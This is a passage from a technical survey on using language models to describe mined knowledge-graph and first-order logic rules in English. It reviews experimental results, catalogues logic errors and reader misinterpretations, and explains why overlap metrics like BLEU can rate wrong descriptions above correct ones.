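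In the first experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo described each rule twice, once with only instructions (zero-shot prompting) and once with instructions and two example rules with their descriptions. Three annotators experienced with logical notation saw each rule, an instantiation of it and both texts. Each annotator picked the better text and then rated it from 1 to 5 for correctness and clarity.

A majority of the three annotators preferred the zero-shot text for 51 rules and the text from the prompt with examples for 49. All three agreed on 48% of the rules, compared with about 25% if they had chosen at random. So for many rules one text was better, but neither prompt had an advantage overall.

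The chosen texts averaged 4.36 for correctness. This overstates how correct a text from a single run of one prompt would be, because *Rule2Text* averages only the preferred of two texts for each rule, and only the ratings of the annotators who preferred it. In the next experiment, where the annotators rated every text, zero-shot descriptions from the same model averaged 3.94. That experiment also used different rules, so selection may explain only part of the difference.

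### Adding the types of the variables

GPT-3.5 Turbo often mistook what kind of thing a variable stood for. The researchers first tried adding an instantiation of the rule to the prompt, but the problem persisted. They then tried listing the possible types of each variable. One of their rules, with its labels shortened, is:

(?b, instance of recurring event, World Series) ⇒ (World Series, events, ?b)

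Here ?b stands for a single edition of the World Series. Freebase lists two types for it, "event" and "sports championship event". A model given the second type is less likely to describe ?b vaguely as "something" that is an instance of the World Series.

The annotators rated descriptions of 100 new rules, 50 from each of the large versions of Freebase. Average correctness rose from 3.94 without types to 4.21 with them, and clarity from 4.12 to 4.19. Nearly all of the gain in correctness came from rules with three atoms, which rose from 3.78 to 4.18, while rules with two atoms rose only from 4.22 to 4.25. This is probably because longer rules tend to have more variables for the model to confuse.

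The annotators also counted omissions and hallucinations, but the table of results contains a mistake. For the prompt with types, the overall averages are 0.05 omitted entities and 0.07 omitted relations per description. The corresponding averages are 0.31 and 0.41 for two-atom rules, and 0.07 and 0.08 for three-atom rules. Every rule has two or three atoms, so the overall averages should fall between those of the two groups, but they are lower than both. The two-atom entries are probably wrong, because the overall averages fit the table's breakdown by kind of relation. A misplaced decimal point would explain the error, since 0.031 and 0.041 would agree with the other figures.

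The hallucination counts don't have this problem. With types in the prompt, the average description contained 0.21 entities and 0.13 relations that were not in the rule, compared with 0.22 and 0.09 without types. The researchers call these numbers negligible and did not report such counts for their next experiment. Calling them negligible seems too generous, because if each extra entity was in a different description, about one description in five contained one.

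### Reasoning in five steps

The third experiment kept the types and added chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The prompt set out five steps:

1. Parse the rule and identify its constants, variables and relations.
2. Choose the type that best fits each variable in context.
3. Interpret each atom using those types.
4. Combine the atoms to work out what the whole rule implies.
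5. Write a concise description.

One of the rules says that any accommodation of the type "Luxury Resort" has the price range "High end". The model should first find two constants, "Luxury Resort" and "High end", and one variable, ?a, and then identify ?a as an accommodation. Next, it should read the atoms as "this accommodation is a luxury resort" and "this accommodation is in the high-end price range", join them with an "if", and then write the sentence. The prompt also included two rules worked through in this way.

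The researchers gave this prompt to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using the same 100 rules as before. The table shows average correctness out of 5, including the results from the previous experiment. "Ordinary relations" have neither a mediator nor a concatenated label.

| Rules | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | GPT-3.5, types | GPT-3.5, types and steps | GPT-4o mini, types and steps | Gemini 2.0 Flash, types and steps |
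|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.94 | 4.21 | 4.28 | 4.45 | 4.67 |
| Two atoms | 4.22 | 4.25 | 4.38 | 4.52 | 4.80 |
| Three atoms | 3.78 | 4.18 | 4.22 | 4.42 | 4.61 |
| Ordinary relations | 4.04 | 4.32 | 4.40 | 4.50 | 4.70 |
| With a mediator | 4.15 | 4.36 | 4.13 | 4.24 | 4.69 |
| With a concatenated relation | 3.63 | 3.88 | 4.10 | 4.50 | 4.63 |

With the steps, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose by only 0.07 overall and fell on rules with mediators. The overall gain may have come from the two worked examples instead. Switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini with the same prompt added 0.39. The researchers did not test Gemini or GPT-4o mini without the steps, so these results don't show how much the steps helped either model.

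Shorter rules scored higher in every column. But a rule with three atoms still has only two conditions, so the experiment provides little evidence of how these models would handle a tree path with eight conditions or a rule with nested exceptions.

Gemini's average of 4.67 would result from two perfect descriptions and one rated 4. Its texts were the shortest. For the rule about resorts, Gemini wrote "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range", while GPT-4o mini wrote a longer "if … then" sentence. Gemini's version reads better and, like "birds fly", allows for exceptions, which suits a mined rule. But neither sentence gives the rule's confidence.

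In rare cases, Gemini added a remark such as "Note: This rule is likely flawed." This may help an editor decide whether to keep the rule, but it is a comment on the rule and not part of its content, so a faithful description should leave it out or clearly set it apart.

### When the graph has no types

Many graphs don't record entity types. To test whether a model could supply them, the researchers removed the types from the Freebase prompts and asked Gemini to infer them from the relation labels and three random instantiations of each rule. Gemini then described the same 100 rules. The annotators gave these descriptions an average of 4.53 for correctness, compared with 4.67 when the prompts included Freebase's own types.

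The inferred types were mostly accurate, but a few were too narrow. One rule concerned competitors in tournaments with several events. All three of its random instantiations were about tennis, so Gemini gave one variable the type "tennis player" when the correct type was "professional athlete". A description with the narrower type would wrongly limit the rule to tennis, and a reader who saw only the text would have no reason to suspect the error.

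Three examples are often too few to show the range of a rule's instantiations. If 80% of the instantiations are about tennis, three random ones will all be about tennis 51% of the time (0.8³). With ten, the figure falls to 11% (0.8¹⁰). A program could reduce the risk further by choosing instantiations that differ as much as possible.

Even a correct type adds a word that the formula doesn't contain. This is harmless if the type follows from the relation. For instance, if only athletes can be competitors in the graph, "if an athlete competes in a tournament" covers the same cases as the rule. But if the graph also lists teams or horses as competitors, the word "athlete" excludes them. Freebase also has this problem, because its relations and types match only approximately.

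Entity types are much easier to find in ogbl-biokg, a biomedical knowledge graph with only five types: diseases, proteins, drugs, side effects and protein functions. Each entity's identifier begins with its type, as in "drug_742", so a program can read the type from the instantiations and the model doesn't need to infer it.

### Training a small model

A hospital may not want to send rules about its patients to an outside company, and paying for a large model to describe every rule can be expensive. AMIE found 145,114 rules in ogbl-biokg alone. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, by continuing its training on examples of this task.

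No suitable examples existed, and writing descriptions by hand would have required people who understood both the subject and the notation, so Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote them. The same model, given a second prompt, then graded the descriptions against the rules. The plan was to accept descriptions with high grades and have people correct those with low grades. This produced two sets of 500 rules with descriptions, one for Freebase and one for ogbl-biokg, each split into 400 pairs for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. Pairs that people had annotated directly went only into the validation and test sets.

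To fit the model on a single graphics card, the researchers compressed its weights to four bits each. They then trained it in two passes through the 400 pairs, two pairs at a time.

After training, Zephyr's wording was much closer to the reference texts for both graphs. The researchers did not ask people to rate whether its descriptions were correct, so its correctness can't be compared with Gemini's score of 4.67. Gemini both wrote and graded the training texts, so any mistake it tends to make when writing and miss when grading would enter the training data as a correct answer. Having people check a random sample of the highly graded pairs would show how often this happens.

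### A model trained on logic exercises

AMIE's rules are too simple to test whether a trained model can handle nested logic. Jia (2026), in *FOL2NS*, tested this with T5-large, an older language model. The training data came from FOLIO, a collection of reasoning exercises in which experts had paired English sentences with formulas of first-order logic. FOLIO was originally meant for translating English into logic, but Jia used it to train the model to translate logic into English. Jia split the exercises into single statements and removed duplicates, which left 3,625 pairs, and used 80% for training and the rest for validation.

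T5's vocabulary has no logical symbols. Jia first tried adding them, but the model failed to recognise them, so Jia replaced each symbol with words. The symbol ∀ became "For All", → became "implies", and ⊕, which means "one or the other but not both", became "XOR".

Jia measured how deeply a formula is nested by its quantifier depth (the quantifiers are "for all" and "there exists"). An atom has depth 0. Negating a formula doesn't change its depth, and a formula that joins two others has the larger of their depths. Each quantifier adds 1 to the depth of the formula it governs. Written out in full, the mined rule about mothers and husbands begins with "for all m, for all c, for all f", so it has depth 3. It is still fairly easy to read because all three quantifiers come at the start. Jia's harder formulas have quantifiers inside the conditions, so a translator must keep track of which part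 of the formula each one governs.

For the test, a program generated 3,071 formulas and filled them with random predicates and entities. A typical formula combines rural regions with laboratories that endorse things. The random content makes the test demanding, because a model can't produce the right sentence by relying on what is usually true.

There were no reference texts, so Jia judged the results by reading a sample. Nearly all the sentences were grammatical and smooth, but fewer than half of the examples fully preserved the formula's logical structure. The model often flattened nested parts into a simple list or changed an exclusive "or" to an ordinary one. With an exclusive "or", the loan rule would not deny an applicant who had both late payments and a young account, but with an ordinary "or" it would.

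In one test output, the model dropped a "not" from part of the formula. That part says that exactly one of two things is true of a person: the person does not study, or the person does not develop a bicycle. The model wrote that a person "either studies or does not develop a bicycle". Removing one negation from an exclusive "or" reverses it, so if "either … or" means "but not both", the sentence is true exactly when that part of the formula is false. The example that Jia uses to introduce the system also contains an incorrect connective.

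Another formula means, roughly, that if everyone endorses, then some region is rural and every laboratory endorses. Jia prints two translations of it, apparently from different versions of the model. In one, a region is rural or the laboratory endorses the region, which drops the "if" and changes AND to OR. In the other, if a person endorses a product, the region is rural and "the laboratory is also rural". This keeps the "if" and the AND but gives the laboratory the wrong property.

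The model added the product partly because the formula is defective. "Endorses" normally takes two arguments, the endorser and the thing endorsed, but this formula gives it only one, so the model supplied the other. The test set has other faults of this kind, such as "has an office in" taking one argument in one formula and two in another. Some of the hallucinations therefore fill in what a defective formula leaves out. A program that checked the number of arguments before calling the model would catch such cases, and would also be useful for rules written or edited by hand.

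Some generation settings also matter for rules. T5 originally stopped after 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would cut off a description of the loan rule before its last condition. Jia raised the limit to 64, and the validation results improved. Another setting, commonly used to stop a model from repeating itself endlessly, prevented the model from producing the same pair of consecutive tokens twice. But some faithful descriptions need repetition. A strict ban would rule out the version of the loan rule that states the income condition twice.

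T5-large is a weak model by current standards, so its failure rate is a poor guide to how often newer models fail. The kinds of error it made are more informative, because most were hard to notice in fluent English.

### Dividing the work between a program and a model

In the previous section, language models wrote templates or programs in advance, and ordinary code then produced every text. *A Map–Summarize Framework for Answer Set Verbalization* (Alviano, Capalbo and Piccolo, 2026) tests generators in which a language model writes each final text, sometimes from material prepared by a program.

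The input comes from answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver takes rules and facts and finds collections of atoms that can all be true together, called answer sets. For a Sudoku puzzle, the answer set might contain assign((2,1),3), meaning that cell (2,1) has the value 3. A list of hundreds of such atoms is precise but tiring to read.

The method has two stages. The first, mapping, prepares the atoms, usually by turning them into short pieces of text or adding notes on what their predicates mean. The second, summarising, uses a language model to combine the prepared atoms into a readable description. The researchers compared several ways of mapping. The table gives times for Mistral 3, the best of the eight open models they tested.

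| What the mapping stage does | Calls to the model | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the raw atoms | 1 | 65 seconds |
| Passes on the atoms with a note on what each predicate means | 1 | 65 seconds |
| Has the model put all the atoms into words at once | 2 | 241 seconds |
| Has the model put the atoms into words one predicate at a time | 1 per predicate, plus 1 | 309 seconds |
| Fills in a template for each atom | 1 | 67 seconds |

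The template for the Sudoku atom is "Cell {x1} is assigned value {x2}".

The first comparison used requests to a fashion shopping assistant. When the model received only the raw atoms, it often left out important constants. Templates and notes about the predicates each brought the texts much closer to the references, by almost the same amount. Handling one predicate at a time worked about as well but took nearly five times as long. For simple facts, a short explanation of each predicate in the prompt may be enough. The same approach should work for Freebase's labels, where a note could explain what a concatenated relation means.

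Templates had a clearer advantage on a harder task. The researchers used a tool that explains why a Sudoku cell can or cannot have a particular value, and outputs the reasons as a network of atoms. For example, cell (2,2) cannot be 2 because another cell in the same row already has that value. Seven experts compared 15 pairs of descriptions without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged 92% of the template-based descriptions logically correct and 2% incorrect, compared with 82% correct and 7% incorrect for those based on notes. The rest were unclear. The experts preferred the template-based description in 46% of cases and the other in 28%.

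They gave the descriptions lower ratings for how well the facts supported them. Only 79% of the template-based texts passed this test, against 73% of the others. The templates had turned each atom into words correctly, so the failures probably arose when the model combined the pieces. With only 15 pairs, the difference between the methods is too small to mean much, but both failed often enough to matter.

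This is a bigger concern for rules than for answer sets. All the atoms in an answer set are true together, so the model mostly needs to join them with "and". Much of a rule's meaning depends on how its conditions are joined. Even if a program put each of the loan rule's three conditions into words correctly, a model that combined them freely could get the grouping wrong. It would be safer for the program to write the whole sentence, including the grouping, and for the model only to smooth the wording. A person or another program could then compare the smoothed sentence with the original.

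### Newer models

The *Rule2Text* experiments used three models chosen partly for their low cost, and much stronger models have since replaced them. No one appears to have published a test of 2026 models on the same task, so the size of the improvement is unknown, though several studies of related tasks give some indication.

The clearest results are for the opposite direction, from English into logic. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested translations of 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of the statements accepted, while GPT-5.2 had 21% in a single attempt. Most of the remaining failures were the judge's mistakes. A review classed only 4 of the two newer models' 54 rejections as translation errors. A model that writes nested formulas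 this accurately probably also reads them well, and should make far fewer scope errors than T5 did. But it can still describe a formula ambiguously even if it understands it.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to translate formal versions of Texas traffic and wildlife laws back into English. This was one step in a longer chain of translations, and the main test was whether the whole chain preserved the meaning, so the results do not directly measure the quality of the English.

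Some learned rules have placeholders instead of names for their predicates. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) describes a system that learns such rules from images. Its developers asked GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to put the placeholders into words, and all three gave the same results. The agreement is encouraging, but models with similar training could also agree on a wrong name.

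*Empowering Users in Graph Rule Mining via Large Language Models* (Cambria, Invernici and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to *Rule2Text*. It uses one prompt to turn a user's request into a query for mining rules, and another to explain the rules it finds. It tests only the first prompt, with 15 runs of simple requests per model. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a correct query in all 15 runs, and GPT-5 mini in 13.

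In one of their examples, a capable model filled a gap without being asked. The user wanted rules about "fragile patients", and the model wrote a query for patients over 70. That cutoff is a reasonable guess, but the user didn't specify it. The untested prompt for explaining rules also encourages additions, since it includes instructions to reflect on possible applications. A reader would need to know which parts of the explanation come from the rule and which come from that reflection. However, the prompt also provides each rule's support and confidence, which even the strongest model can't work out from the formula alone, with instructions to explain what they imply.

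## How a fluent description gets a rule wrong

Language models make most of their mistakes in fluent English, so a description seldom looks wrong on its own. Someone who also has the rule can prove that the description doesn't match it by finding one case where the two give different results, such as a loan applicant whom a lender would refuse under the rule but not under the description.

### A catalogue of errors

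"Loan rule" in this table means the running example, which denies the loan if income is below 30,000 AND (there are at least two late payments OR the account is under a year old).

| Error | Rule | Wrong description | Case that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | Loan rule | Refuse anyone with at least two late payments or an account under a year old. | Earns 80,000, three late payments: refused only under the description |
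| Reversed direction | Anyone who works in a city lives there. | Anyone who lives in a city works there. | A retired resident of Lyon: breaks only the description |
| Wrong grouping | Loan rule | Refuse anyone who earns under 30,000 and has at least two late payments, and also anyone whose account is under a year old. | Earns 80,000, account six months old: refused only under the description |
| Quantifier scope | Everyone loves someone or other. | There is someone whom everyone loves. | Two people who each love only the other: break only the description |
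| Inverted exception | Loan rule | Refuse anyone earning under 30,000, unless they have at least two late payments or an account under a year old. | Earns 20,000, three late payments: refused only under the rule |
| Shifted threshold | Loan rule | Refuse anyone earning under 30,000 who has either more than two late payments or an account under a year old. | Earns 20,000, exactly two late payments, account ten years old: refused only under the rule |
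| Over-narrow type | A rule about all athletes in a tournament | The same rule, but about tennis players | A gymnast: covered only by the rule |

The effect of dropping a condition depends on how it was joined to the rest. The description in the table omits the income condition, which was joined to the others by AND, so it applies to too many people. Dropping the account condition, which is one side of an OR, would make the description apply to too few. Under that description, an applicant who earned 20,000, had no late payments and opened the account last month would not be refused.

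A reversed rule is easy to miss because the reversed sentence may also be true, or nearly true, but it is a different rule with a different confidence. In the first section's invented graph of seven people, the original rule has a confidence of 60% (3/5), because five people have a recorded workplace. The reversed rule has a confidence of 50% (3/6), because six people have a recorded home.

The inverted exception reverses the correct decision for every applicant with a low income. The correct "unless" sentence in the first section negates both conditions and joins them with "and". If it kept the "or", the lender would refuse only applicants who had both late payments and a new account.

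Quantifier scope depends on the order of "for all" and "there is". Calò and colleagues give the intended formula for "everyone loves someone" as:

∀x(Person(x) → ∃y(Person(y) ∧ Love(x, y)))

In ∀x ∃y loves(x, y), y is chosen after x, so each person may love someone different. Putting ∃y first would require everyone to love the same person. The same problem can arise with the mined rule that citizens of countries with an official language speak some language, because the rule's head contains a new variable for the language. The description "All these people speak a language" could mean that they all share one. If a Brazilian and a Korean have no language in common, that reading is false, but the rule can still hold.

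### Two readings of the loan rule

The loan rule is I and (L or A), where I stands for low income, L for late payments and A for a new account. A sentence that leaves out the brackets can be misread as (I and L) or A.

If the account is at least a year old, A is false and both readings reduce to "I and L". If the account is new and the income is low, both readings lead to refusal. The readings differ only for applicants with a new account and an adequate income, all of whom the incorrect reading refuses and the correct one does not, whatever their payment record. These applicants make up two of the eight possible combinations of I, L and A, but their share of real applicants depends on the lender's customers.

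One of the sentences that Calò and colleagues tested has the same fault. The formula is (B or not B) and C, where B means that object b is a cube and C means that object c is a cube. Their nearly literal generator produced a sentence of the form "B or it is not the case that B and C", which has at least three readings:

| Reading | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| (B or not B) and C | c is a cube |
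| B or (not B and C) | at least one of the two is a cube |
| B or not (B and C) | true whatever shapes they are |

If neither object is a cube, the first two readings are false and the third is true. Ranta's grammar avoided the problem by producing a list under "All these hold", with one bullet for "B or not B" and another for C.

### "Not both" and "neither … nor"

The example that Jia uses to introduce FOL2NS shows how a small change of wording can alter the logic. The formula is:

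∀a(HasOfficeIn(a) → ∀chef(¬LivesIn(chef, zone) ∨ ¬IsThoughtful(chef)))

In the model's sentence, a chef who has an office in a building "neither lives in the zone nor is thoughtful". Let Z mean that the chef lives in the zone and T that the chef is thoughtful. The part of the formula after the arrow is "not Z or not T", which by De Morgan's laws is the same as "not both Z and T". The model's sentence means "not Z and not T", which is stronger.

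| Lives in the zone | Thoughtful | Formula: not both | Sentence: neither … nor |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | false | false |
| yes | no | true | false |
| no | yes | true | false |
| no | no | true | true |

A chef who lives in the zone but isn't thoughtful satisfies the formula but violates the sentence, as does a thoughtful chef who lives elsewhere. "Neither … nor" would be correct if the negation covered a whole OR. For instance, one student who edited Ranta's output correctly turned ¬(Tet(b) ∨ Tet(d)) into "Neither b nor d is a tetrahedron".

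The sentence also merges two variables. In the formula, the office belongs to a, who need not be the chef. If an accountant has an office, the formula restricts every chef, including chefs without offices. A thoughtful chef with no office who lives in the zone would then make the formula false, but would not violate the sentence, which covers only chefs with offices.

Even the word "chef" adds a condition that isn't in the formula. Jia's program used it as a variable name, but no atom requires that variable to be a chef, so the formula, read strictly, applies to everyone.

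Jia prints a second translation of this formula, in which a chef has an office, lives in a zone "and is thoughtful". This translation omits the "if" and both negations. If it refers to the same zone as the formula, it describes exactly the kind of chef that would make the formula false, so the translation and the formula can't both be true.

### Missing rates

A description can get every condition right and still misrepresent a rule that holds only some of the time. For example, Gemini's "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range" omits how often the rule holds. *Rule2Text* does not report this rule's confidence, which could be as low as the miner's threshold of 0.1, so the sentence may be a fair summary or a gross exaggeration.

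The rule could have a confidence of 10% in either of two graphs, and a reader of the sentence couldn't tell which one it came from. One graph might contain 1,000 luxury resorts but record a price range for only 100 of them, always "High end". The sentence could then be true of every resort, because the other 900 prices are unknown. Another graph might record a price range for all 1,000 and list only 100 as "High end", so the sentence would be wrong about nine resorts in ten.

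GPT-4o mini described the same rule with an "if … then" sentence. *Domain Effects on Interpretations* (2024) distinguishes two ways of understanding a general "if". On the deterministic interpretation, any exception makes the statement false. For example, "water expands when frozen" is false because water does not expand when it freezes under very high pressure. On the probabilistic interpretation, the statement can be true if exceptions are unlikely or rare. In the second graph, GPT-4o mini's sentence would be false on both interpretations.

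Replacing the number with vague words can mislead readers. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) describes an experiment in which people given weak evidence of a defendant's guilt tended to become less convinced of the guilt, as if the evidence pointed the other way. Another experiment compared numbers, verbal labels, a table and a visual scale for expressing the strength of evidence, and numbers worked best. Both experiments concerned forensic evidence in trials, but the same could happen with a mined rule. A reader told there is "limited evidence" that luxury resorts are expensive might conclude that they are usually cheap.

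### Readers who turn "if" into "only if"

People also misread descriptions that are correct. Kliegr and colleagues reviewed twenty cognitive biases from psychology and applied them to learned rules. They found no earlier study of these biases that focused on machine learning, so most of their advice is based on experiments about other topics.

One of the best-studied misreadings concerns "if". People who hear "If you mow the lawn, I will give you 5 dollars" often conclude that they won't get the money if they don't mow. Linguists call this inference conditional perfection. The sentence doesn't rule out other ways of earning the five dollars.

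Liu and Barthel (2021), in *Semantics Processing of Conditional Connectives*, tested how people interpret "if" and "only if". They had 18 German speakers read short stories and complete the last sentence of each. In one story, Kristian is reading the newspaper and decides that if the articles are interesting, he will cut one out. The articles turn out not to be interesting, and participants had to finish a sentence about what he cut out. When the condition in a story was false, 85% of completions after "if" were negative, for instance that Kristian cut out nothing. With "only if", the figure was 99%.

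The stories encouraged this inference because each mentioned only one possible reason for the outcome. In another part of the study, 100 people wrote their own sentences with "if". A research assistant judged that the inference held for 121 of the 181 usable sentences, about two-thirds.

Suppose a lender has forty rules for refusing loans and sends a customer a faithful description of one. If that rule doesn't apply to a customer who earns 40,000, the customer may conclude that approval is certain, although one of the other 39 rules could still apply. The lender can block this inference by adding, "There are other grounds for refusal." *Processing Attenuating NPIs in Indicative and Counterfactual Conditionals* gives a similar example, in which a speaker promises five dollars for mowing the lawn and then offers five dollars for cleaning up the garage too. People also resist the inference when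 they already know of other ways to reach the same result, so a loan officer who knows the other rules is less likely to make this mistake than a customer.

Emphasis may also matter. Farr (2011), in *Focus Influences the Presence of Conditional Perfection*, found the inference significantly more often when the "if" clause was the focus of the sentence, and infrequently when it was not. However, Cariani and Rips, in *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*, found no evidence that the question a sentence answers triggers the inference, though a question such as "When do you refuse a loan?" would presumably put the "if" clause in focus.

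Even when the loan rule is the lender's whole policy, "only if" is still risky. When the condition in Liu and Barthel's stories was true, all completions after "if" were positive, but 11% of those after "only if" were negative. Some readers evidently took "only if" to mean that the condition was necessary but might not be enough. "If and only if" is exact but unfamiliar. Liu and Barthel found the German equivalent only 35 times in a collection of more than 46 billion words. Two plain sentences would be clearer, one giving the grounds for refusal and one saying that the lender approves everyone else.

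Percentages can cause a similar confusion. The rule "if it has a trunk, it is an elephant" has a different confidence from its reverse, "if it is an elephant, it has a trunk". In an experiment by Villejoubert and Mandel that Kliegr and colleagues describe in their review, people estimated how likely something was to belong to a class, and about half of them gave mostly estimates that fitted the reverse probability. The review's summary table recommends training in probability theory, but the only study of such training that the review cites found that it didn't help with this error. Naming the group that the percentage refers to is probably more useful, as in "of the animals with trunks, 95% are elephants".

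### "And" between conditions

In logic, "A and B" is true only of cases that meet both conditions. In English, "He invited friends and colleagues" normally means he invited both groups, and most of the guests may belong to only one. In *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) studied the phrase "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", from a famous experiment on probability. According to Kliegr and colleagues, about half of the participants found the phrase ambiguous. When participants shaded a diagram to show how they understood it, about a quarter marked everyone in either group.

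Tentori and Crupi (2012), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, dispute the argument that Hertwig and colleagues based on these results and question whether their evidence is relevant. The two groups mainly disagree about whether the meaning of "and" explains people's errors in the famous conjunction fallacy experiment. For rule descriptions, how often people misread "and" in an actual rule matters more.

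In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2018) showed paid online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada pairs of learned rules and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. One rule classed a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise. Another required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. The rules in a pair applied to about the same number of cases, but workers tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms and about quality of life in cities. Length made no clear difference for rules about films or traffic accidents.

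A reader who takes "and" to mean "or" will think that each added condition makes a rule apply to more cases, which could explain the preference for longer rules. The researchers therefore added quiz questions in which one rule had two conditions that could not both be true. Workers who understood "and" should have seen that this rule could never apply. The failure rate on the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and weakened for mushrooms. The correlation between length and plausibility, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.20 to −0.03 for cities and from 0.37 to 0.28 for mushrooms.

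Some workers may have failed because they did not notice that the conditions were incompatible, so these figures don't measure only misreadings of "and". Still, the rules appeared as bulleted lists under the word "simultaneously", which is clearer than most descriptions.

Kliegr and colleagues recommend using "and" to join full statements rather than groups of people or things. "The lender refuses applicants with low incomes and new accounts" could mean that either problem is enough for a refusal. A long-standing customer with a low income and no late payments would then expect a refusal that the loan rule does not require. "The lender refuses an applicant whose income is below 30,000 and whose account is under a year old" is longer but much harder to misread.

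### Overlooked support

A description that includes a rule's numbers can still mislead readers who pay attention to only some of them. Kliegr and colleagues illustrate this with a classic question about whether a larger or smaller hospital will have more days on which over 60% of newborns are boys. Only 22% of participants correctly chose the smaller hospital, where percentages vary more because there are fewer births. Similarly, readers may trust a rule's high confidence without asking how many cases it comes from.

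Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this by giving workers the figures for pairs of rules about films. In one pair, the first rule predicted that English-language films were rated bad and was right about 518 of 995 films (52%). The second applied only to English-language films from 2010 and was right about 29 of 55 (53%).

If these films are treated as random samples, the 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 55% for the first rule and about 40% to 66% for the second. The second rule's extra percentage point is therefore not meaningful, and far more evidence supports the first rule.

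Across 32 pairs, the workers who saw such figures preferred rules with higher confidence (a correlation of 0.24), but support had no significant effect (−0.08). Workers who did not see the figures showed no preference for either.

The review recommends giving support as a number of cases instead of a percentage of the data. The workers in this experiment already had this number, in a sentence that explained what it meant, and it made no detectable difference. The review also recommends stating the margin of error, which may work better because it turns the number of cases into a direct warning about the confidence.

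Readers also need to know how common the conclusion is overall. The review describes an experiment in which people judging whether someone was an engineer or a lawyer relied mostly on a personal description and paid little attention to how many of each were in the group. Kliegr and colleagues compare the proportion of each profession to a rule's support, but it is closer to the share of all cases in which the rule's conclusion is true. A rule that is right 52% of the time is barely better than guessing if half of all the films in the data are rated bad, but far better if only a tenth are.

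## Scoring by overlap with a reference text

Checking every description against its rule by hand is slow, so developers often use automatic scores instead. Most of these scores compare the generated text with a reference text, a description that someone has already accepted as correct. The calculation doesn't use the rule itself, so a score is useful only if texts with similar wording have the same meaning.

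Overlap scoring can rate a wrong sentence above a correct one. Suppose the reference text for a simplified loan rule is "the loan is denied if income is below 30,000". Changing "below" to "above" reverses the rule but keeps eight of the nine words. The correct paraphrase "applicants earning under 30,000 are refused" shares only one of its six words, "30,000", with the reference.

### Counting shared words

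Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, introduced the best-known score as a cheap stand-in for human judges of machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The precision pₙ is the share of the generated text's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A word counts only as often as it occurs in the reference, so "the the the the the the the" scores 2/7 against "The cat is on the mat", not 7/7. The full formula is:

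BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

The usual version takes n from 1 to 4 and gives each length a weight wₙ of 1/4, so the exponential equals the fourth root of p₁p₂p₃p₄. BP is a penalty for short texts. It equals 1 if the generated text is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the generated text and r is the length of the reference.

For the "above" sentence, the four precisions are 8/9, 6/8, 5/7 and 4/6, and the lengths are equal, so BLEU is 0.75. The paraphrase shares no pair of consecutive words with the reference, so its p₂ and its BLEU are both 0.

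Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU for whole collections of texts, where a precision of zero is very rare. But adding up the counts over a collection would not help here, because a hundred descriptions with reversed thresholds would still score about 0.75, while a hundred fresh paraphrases would score close to 0.

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of recall-focused scores for summaries. Recall is the share of the reference that the generated text covers. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In a talk, Lin (2004) compared "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" with the reference "police killed the gunman". ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 score the two sentences equally, although the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L gives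 the first 3/4 and the second 2/4.

Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, matched words more flexibly. Their program pairs identical words, then words with the same stem, then synonyms. It computes precision P and recall R from these pairs and combines them with most of the weight on recall:

F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

It then groups the matched words into as few chunks as possible, where the words in each chunk are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. It multiplies F by 1 − 0.5 × (chunks/matches)³. A text with its words in the wrong order has more chunks and loses up to half its score.

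| Score | "… if income is above 30,000" (wrong) | "applicants earning under 30,000 are refused" (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.75 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L (recall) | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| METEOR, identical words only | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| METEOR, if it also pairs "under" with "below" and "refused" with "denied" | 0.88 | 0.29 |

Synonyms help the paraphrase, but the wrong sentence still scores three times as high.

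A reversed rule scores even higher than a reversed threshold. If the reference is "if a person works in a city that person lives there", swapping "works" and "lives" reverses the rule, but every word still matches. ROUGE-1 is then 1, the maximum, and METEOR is 0.95, even though it explicitly penalizes differences in word order.

### Comparing words as vectors

Embedding scores are designed to credit paraphrases by comparing meanings. A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

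*BERTScore* (2019) presents the most widely used score of this kind. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025) sets out the calculation for a generated text of m pieces and a reference of n pieces, where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between piece i of the first and piece j of the second:

P = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ  R = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ sᵢⱼ  F = 2PR / (P + R)

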